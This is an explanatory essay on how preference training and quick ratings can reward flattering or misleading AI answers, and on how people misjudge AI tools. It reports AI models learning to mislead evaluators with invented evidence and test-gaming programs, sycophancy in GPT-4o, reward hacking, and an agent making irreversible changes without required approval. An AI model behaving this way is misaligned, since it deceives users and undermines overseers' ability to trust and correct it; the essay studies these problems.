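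If raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the answers' scores, r_A and r_B, differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from its original behaviour. Perfect training would multiply the model's odds of giving answer A rather than answer B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer cautiously or confidently, and raters prefer the confident version 60% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model would answer confidently 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this kind of amplification in *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

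Preference training also does a lot of good. Without it, a model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" may give the name and then continue with unrelated news items from that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an introduction to the method, argues that the training's effect is best understood through style, such as a warmer tone or the use of lists. Raters can also judge style more quickly than other qualities.

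Raters can't reward what happens after the part of the conversation they see. If two models behave identically for two turns but one stops following the user's instructions by turn thirty, raters who see only the first two turns will give both the same scores, so training on those scores doesn't favour the steadier one. Ratings of single runs can also miss inconsistency, because a system that always fails the same tasks and one that fails at random can earn the same average reward.

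Training on ratings may still improve steadiness as a by-product. A model that learns to give the preferred answer nearly every time also becomes more repeatable, and good behavior learned on early turns may carry over to later ones. But a developer who wants to reward steadiness over fifty turns has to collect feedback on conversations of that length.

### What paid raters overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either very knowledgeable or cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. Paid crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

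| Style of answer | Crowd workers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers rated the assertive answers the most accurate of the three, whereas the researchers found them the least accurate. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because the sample was divided among five styles. The researchers also weren't neutral judges, since they were testing their own hypothesis. Even so, the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

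The evaluators had little time to find the errors. They were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but earned £0.60 for checking two answers against a list of error types. At the reported median pay of over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes for both answers.

In another part of the study, one group marked errors and another gave each answer an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The group marking errors also reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general opinion first, then judge the details to match. This would limit how much a checklist can help.

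Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model can easily acquire a style that raters like. They trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT, using a large collection of its answers from the web. In a blind comparison on 255 requests, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

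In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, while the imitator's was completely wrong. However, the ratings and the test scores came from different questions, so some of the favourable ratings may have been deserved. The imitators had become much better at following instructions, which raters could reasonably value. But such ratings don't show that the imitators matched ChatGPT's knowledge, which several developers were then claiming about similar models.

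Both studies are now dated, because current models make far fewer simple factual errors. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI advice for maritime decisions, such as whether to engage another ship or withdraw. Of 240 answers, 14.6% scored high for plausibility, clarity and usefulness but low for showing what their claims were based on. This is weak evidence of error, because the study didn't test whether the advice was correct, and agreement between raters was low, ranging from 0.04 to 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

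### Training for approval

Rater error is a bigger problem if training teaches a model to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers on two tasks, before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, but at an ordinary speed they could read only about a fifth of it in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, and all had completed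 a training phase in which the researchers removed people who did badly or simply agreed with the model.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to ratings of similar arguments and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly judged programs by a few simple tests.

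| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Change in approval of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But there were only ten of them, and the increase in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

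Approval rose because the trained models made fewer mistakes of the kinds evaluators could spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked more relevant. Before training, the programming model's faulty programs usually failed the evaluator's first test. Afterwards, they could pass every test an evaluator wrote and still fail most of the official ones. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests.

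Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, with a reward for picking the right answer or passing all the official tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose far less. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter more than training in general.

### A disputed demonstration

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the set-up. They accept that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, but question how much this experiment shows about ordinary training.

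In the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. The language model usually didn't have enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so the language model could learn little except persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

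They then reran one of the reading experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

One of Chandna and colleagues' own experiments contradicts their claim that the missing text entirely explains the earlier result. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the older model, or its lack of reasoning, must have contributed too. Their definition of the problem is also strict, because a reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance would be a warning sign as well. They tested only one setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

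In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common outside the richest companies, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to check a long source. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the human evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model could not detect an invented one.

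This criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward came from running the programs. But the experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue for answers it can't work out. This could also happen outside the laboratory, on questions the model can't answer and raters can't check. But leading developers now train much larger models with longer inputs and several kinds of reward, so the increase of 18 to 24 points is not an estimate of their training's effect.

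### Separating style from content on a leaderboard

Public votes on chatbots raise the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same formula that reward models use, but gives each chatbot a single strength s instead of scoring every answer.

In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the site's researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style to the formula:

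P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)))

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). For length, z is based on the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum. The fit estimates each γ, the influence of that feature on votes, together with the models' strengths.

In an invented example where length is the only style feature, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are 600 tokens long while B's are 300. The total inside the formula must be 0.41, as in the earlier calculation, and z is 300/900, or 0.33. If votes across the whole site give a γ of 1.2 for length, then length accounts for 0.40 of the 0.41, and the two models are practically equal once length is controlled for.

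Length had by far the largest influence of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a set of harder requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to a tie for first place.

The adjusted ranking may still be wrong. A longer answer may win because it includes a useful step that the shorter one leaves out, and the regression would attribute some of that advantage to style. The regression also can't correct for features it doesn't include, such as confident wording or flattery. Adjusting the ranking doesn't change the votes, so a reward model fitted to them can still learn the voters' preference for longer answers.

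### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

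The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and didn't say how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

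The tests before release gave mixed signals:

| Check before release | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A dedicated test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

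OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward. A model trained to win such ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people. The expert testers' evidence was more independent, but it was only an impression.

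In its first statement, which a user reposted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and press thumbs-up within seconds, and the rating doesn't change if the decision turns out badly three months later.

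Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. The account includes no results showing how well these commitments worked.

The episode is better evidence that approval can mislead a developer than the laboratory experiment is, because it involved a leading model and real users. But the feedback came from ordinary users reacting to their own conversations, not from trained evaluators. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference, since a hired rater has no personal stake in being told that a plan is brilliant. OpenAI also had no controlled comparison that isolated the effect of the buttons.

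### Do AI judges share these preferences?

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models because the models are faster and cheaper. These AI judges share at least some human preferences. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their imitation models with ChatGPT, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, including high scores for the best imitators.

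Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They had a GPT-4 model judge its own answers, written under different instructions about length, against its normal answers, so the expected win rate was 50%. The win rate rose to 64.3% when the model was asked for more detail and fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise. A regression similar to Chatbot Arena's narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. More detail can improve an answer, but such a large swing within one model shows how much a judge's verdict can depend on an instruction about length.

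AI judges can also have weaknesses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. GPT-4 also often changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Still, it agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That makes it a useful substitute for human raters, but agreeing with people doesn't rule out making the same errors they do.

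Stronger judges are harder to fool with simple padding. These judges are old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026. Researchers are also changing how AI judges work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### Checks that depend less on first impressions

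Developers can reasonably reply that quick human ratings matter less than they did in 2023. They can run a model's code through a full set of tests, check a mathematical answer against the known result, or have specialists grade an answer against a written list of requirements. OpenAI says its training rewards correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as answers that users like.

Automatic checks work well when they cover what matters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding programs for passing all the official tests improved correctness, while rewarding them for passing two easy tests mostly improved approval. Both rewards were automatic. An agent can also exploit a bug in the check, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

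Experts' lists of requirements help only if the people who apply them have the knowledge and time to check each item. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were asked separately about factual errors and still missed most of them. The researchers suggest using a carefully chosen group of trained raters with good incentives, or combining several raters' judgements better. Even experts disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians sometimes did about ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

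Longer trials most directly address the limits of quick ratings. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what happens after an answer and then collecting the rating. With a shopping assistant, for example, the rater would learn whether the recommended product had the promised feature before scoring the recommendation. If the simulation is accurate, this could correct for pleasant answers that lead to bad results. OpenAI's later tests of long, sensitive conversations also cover more than the first reply. But OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gives such tests relative to users' immediate approval, which is the balance it got wrong with GPT-4o.

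## Does experience correct people's judgement, and what else does?

Experience with an AI system doesn't reliably correct people's judgement of it. In the best-known trial, software developers finished the study believing that AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down. Some changes to how a system presents its answers make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but can also make them less likely to accept right ones.

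### The METR trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own working times. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

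| | Effect of AI on the time a job takes |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before each job | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The developers believed that AI had cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, but it had actually lengthened it to 119. Taking part in the study moved their estimate by 4 percentage points, but it would have had to move by 43 to be accurate.

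The same developers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it. They had probably learned this from years of seeing how long such work takes. They never saw the effect of AI in the same way, because someone who finishes a job in two hours with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it. They could have compared their recorded times with and without AI, but each developer had only about 15 jobs of very different lengths, so a 19% difference would have been hard to spot. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may have made it feel quicker.

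AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before the trial about as much as it slowed the others. Becker and colleagues also found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but that is a short time compared with a year of daily work. The developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, so the slowdown may not apply to people working on new or unfamiliar code.

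### What had changed by 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now saved the returning developers 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

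METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Pay had also dropped to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

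AI has therefore probably gone from slowing such developers down to speeding them up. It is less clear whether they now judge its effect any better, because the update doesn't compare the time they think they save with the time they actually save. If the true saving is now 18%, a developer who has believed in a 20% saving since early 2025 would be about right because the tools improved, without having learned anything.

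A survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May relies entirely on self-reports. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to produce things that weren't worth much effort before, such as an interactive dashboard for data.

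By comparison, a time saving of 18% makes someone only about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people and somewhat later tools, and the trial missed many of the keenest users, so the difference doesn't measure exaggeration. But METR has other reasons to doubt the largest claims. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more in at least two answers. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

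METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that the staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their answers because of it. If so, learning about a measured result corrected their judgement when using the tools had not. They may also have over-corrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

### Why use may fail to teach

People learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a user checks 30 at random and recognises every error among them. The user will find about three errors. If they count all the unchecked answers as right, they will conclude that the assistant is right about 97% of the time, and may decide to check less. With ten checks, they will find about one error and conclude that it is right about 99% of the time. More use then makes them more certain of a figure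 that is too high. They could avoid this mistake by counting errors only among the answers they checked, since three in 30 gives the true error rate of 10%.

Learning from errors is even harder when people discover them late. A wrong figure in a tidy ledger may go unnoticed until the end of the year, when nobody remembers which edit introduced it.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before running a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. That could be sensible, since most commands are harmless. To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session,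 one request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and the fastest clickers may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even with those reservations, manual approval can't offer much protection if about six in seven paid testers clicked past it.

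Paying attention doesn't always help, however. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, sometimes after seeing a warning algorithm's prediction. Compared with working without AI, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Presumably, a 100% drop means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

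The researchers believe the predictions changed how the participants thought about the patients. They don't think the participants had stopped trying. They also say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably shows who will recover from its errors. A dozen licensed nurses is a small group for testing that, but the result fits the developers' failure to judge AI's effect on their own work.

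### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next) compared with 5% for new users.

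Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their rate of intervention per turn nearly doubled, but even that doesn't show that they supervise more closely.

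A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, and Anthropic doesn't count a refusal as an interruption. Once users turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise while total objections fell. For example, if a turn contained five permission requests and a user had a 3% chance of refusing each one, independently of the others, that user would object in about 14% of turns, more than the 9% in which experienced users interrupt.

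People who use the agent hundreds of times probably also differ from those who soon give up, and may give it harder work. In requests that reached Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex. Longer tasks offer more chances for error, but checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

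Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Improvements in the agent may explain both changes. Anthropic also argues that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle, which would mean they under-trust it. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, whereas only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, and a 50% chance of failure is also a good reason for users to keep supervising the agent.

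Knowledge of the subject may matter more than practice with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate each user's expertise from the transcript. Claude took about 12 actions per message from experts and about five per message from novices. Users with at least intermediate expertise achieved success confirmed by evidence, such as passing tests, in 28% to 33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached confirmed success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

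These figures suggest that people can safely delegate more when they know enough to recognise bad work. But part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Claude rated them. It used the same transcript for both ratings, and treated a user's habit of correcting it as a sign of expertise. The developers in METR's study were experts in their projects and still misjudged how much time AI saved them. Knowing a subject may help people spot faulty work without helping them judge how useful the tool is overall.

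To tell complacency from better supervision, researchers would need to know how many serious errors users catch, which approval and interruption rates don't show. The test with dangerous commands measured this, but Anthropic reported no comparison of new and experienced Claude Code users.

### When does a warning help?

A warning that makes people reject more answers can lower their accuracy if it also puts them off right ones. For a yes-or-no question, people's accuracy after seeing an AI's answer is

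accuracy = r × a_right + (1 − r) × (1 − a_wrong)

where r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and a_right and a_wrong are the shares of its right and wrong answers that people accept. Here is an invented example:

| | Without warning | With warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People accept right answers | 90% | 85% |
| People accept wrong answers | 80% | 65% |
| Their accuracy if the AI is right half the time | 55% | 60% |
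| Their accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time | 86.5% | 82.5% |

The warning reduces acceptance of wrong answers three times as much as acceptance of right ones, but it still makes people less accurate when the AI is usually right. An experiment that includes many wrong answers can therefore make a remedy look more helpful than it would be in everyday use.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged wording as a warning. They gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, one group without hedges, one with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", and one with impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…".

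First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People who saw these hedges also gave more correct answers than people who saw none. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. An unplanned analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The system also hedged some of its right answers, which may have led people to reject correct advice, but first-person hedges still improved accuracy overall in this experiment.

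People rely on an answer much more when it is worded confidently. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". Every reported percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little. A hedge that reduces reliance to 4% has almost the same effect as withholding the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

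Hedges should therefore appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which language models' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to accuracy. The reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues indicated that a model's internal probabilities can be a better basis for wording hedges.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think about a problem before they accept advice, such as asking for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps reduced reliance on wrong AI recommendations significantly more than explanations did. It studied decision-support AI before chatbots became common. People who commit to an answer first might also stick to it when the AI is right, so trials need to report how often people reject good advice.

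People tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them perform better, so a developer who chose features by user ratings might remove a step that improved performance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the extra thinking.

Asking people to think at every step may make them click more without thinking more. Claude Code users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Users probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds, not because the plans were wrong. Still, the difference suggests that people think more about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

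### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the hedging study's researchers, looked for features that help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, came with an explanation, and included clickable sources.

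| Feature of the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Clickable sources | Higher, but less so than with an explanation | Lower |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | Lower |

Sources have the best record of the remedies here, because they led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. But they can help only if they are accurate and people use them. Kim and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study of AI search rarely clicked on links, and that researchers have found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in such products.

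The evidence on contradictions is more limited. They occurred naturally in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 participants per condition, also found that contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Contradictions can also appear between answers. One participant in the think-aloud study trusted ChatGPT less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. An app could reveal such differences by running each question twice and showing both answers. System B fails at random and gets 80% of single answers right. When its two answers matched, they would be right about 94% of the time (64 of 68), even if every pair of wrong answers matched. If system A always failed in the same way, its two answers would always match, so the second run would add nothing.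 A diabetic user who asked Claude twice about the cheese sandwich would see nearly the same wrong figure both times, and might well trust it more.

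## How can instability and over-trust be measured together?

Researchers can measure both in one study by showing people a few of a system's outputs, asking them to predict how well it will do on further runs, and then carrying out those runs. They can subtract the observed success rate from the predicted one, but the difference means little unless the observed rate is precise and undistorted by mistakes in the test.

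### What a few successes can rule out

If a system succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, it will succeed n times in a row with probability p^n. Testers who see n successes and no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate they can't rule out is

p_low = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lowest success rate still compatible with them |
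| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |

The last line comes from solving 0.99^n = 0.05. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, or 473 runs if one fails. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out failure rates above 3/n. These limits are one-sided. A standard two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which reduces the lower limit on the success rate to 2.5% after one success and 48% after five.

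A system that has succeeded five times in a row probably succeeds more than 55% of the time, but five runs are too few to establish that, so the limits are not best guesses.

The runs also have to be independent. With the deterministic software described earlier, 300 replays of one prompt would give the same answer 300 times and count as a single run. If the 300 runs are on 300 different tasks, they put an upper limit on the average failure rate over tasks of that kind, but any one of those tasks could still fail half the time. If a vendor recorded ten runs and published the best one, the calculation doesn't apply.

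*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single test run misses harmful actions by an AI agent. Nine models worked on simulated customer-service and IT databases across 2,128 runs. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database, and a program compared the contents before and after to find harmful changes outside the agent's instructions. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before making an irreversible change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, one test run would miss the behaviour 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

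In the development phase, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage at least once. For these pairs, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time on average. In a later set of models, for which Khurdi had fixed the analysis in advance, the figure was 57.5%, but it rests on only five pairs, below his preset minimum of eight. Pairs that cause damage very rarely may never have shown it in 8 or 16 runs, so the miss rate for all risky pairs is probably higher. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its description of one-run audits as "structurally blind" is slightly overstated, since a single run did reveal the damage 20% of the time in the first set and 42.5% in the second.

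### Where the variation comes from

Scores differ because some tasks are harder than others, because a replay can turn out differently, and because the wording changes. Here are invented long-run pass rates for four tasks, each with two wordings:

| Task | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

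The overall pass rate is 60%, so the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It splits into three parts that add up exactly:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Variance of the four task averages | 0.1400 | 58% |
| Wordings | Average squared distance of each rate from its task's average | 0.0125 | 5% |
| Replays | Average of p(1 − p) over the eight rates | 0.0875 | 36% |

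In a real test, nobody knows the long-run pass rates, and with only a few replays, the observed rates would differ between tasks by chance alone. Testers can instead use pairs of replays to estimate the variance between tasks, which equals the chance that two replays of the same task both pass, minus the square of the average pass rate. Koc and colleagues' figures for GPT-6 Astra in ShellBench imply that two attempts both passed 53.7% of the time. Subtracting the square of the average pass rate, 0.625², leaves 0.147 of a total variance of 0.234. So about 63% of the variance came from differences between tasks and set-ups, and 37% from differences between replays.

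On other benchmarks, differences between repeated runs have accounted for a larger share of the variance. Khurdi cites a pilot for ClawsBench, a test of office agents with 30 repeats per task, in which the share was about half. In his own data on damage, covering 100 pairs of model and task, it was about 79%. He warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the ClawsBench figure is based on graded scores and his is based on a yes-or-no event. Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. For the 13 damaging pairs in the development phase, the estimated variance between pairs was negative, so the software reported zero. That zero doesn't show that the pairs were alike, because 13 were too few to detect a difference.

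### More tasks or more replays?

In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, the uncertainty of an average score has one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of the answers. With wordings added, the variance of the average over n tasks, with W wordings of each and K replays of each wording, is

Var = (V_task + V_wording / W + V_replay / (W × K)) / n

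Increasing n shrinks every part, but adding replays shrinks only the last one. The next table uses the invented variances above and assumes that the tasks and wordings are random samples from larger pools.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 tasks, four replays of one wording | 400 | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, one run of each of four wordings | 400 | 4.1 points |
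| 400 tasks, one run each | 400 | 2.4 points |

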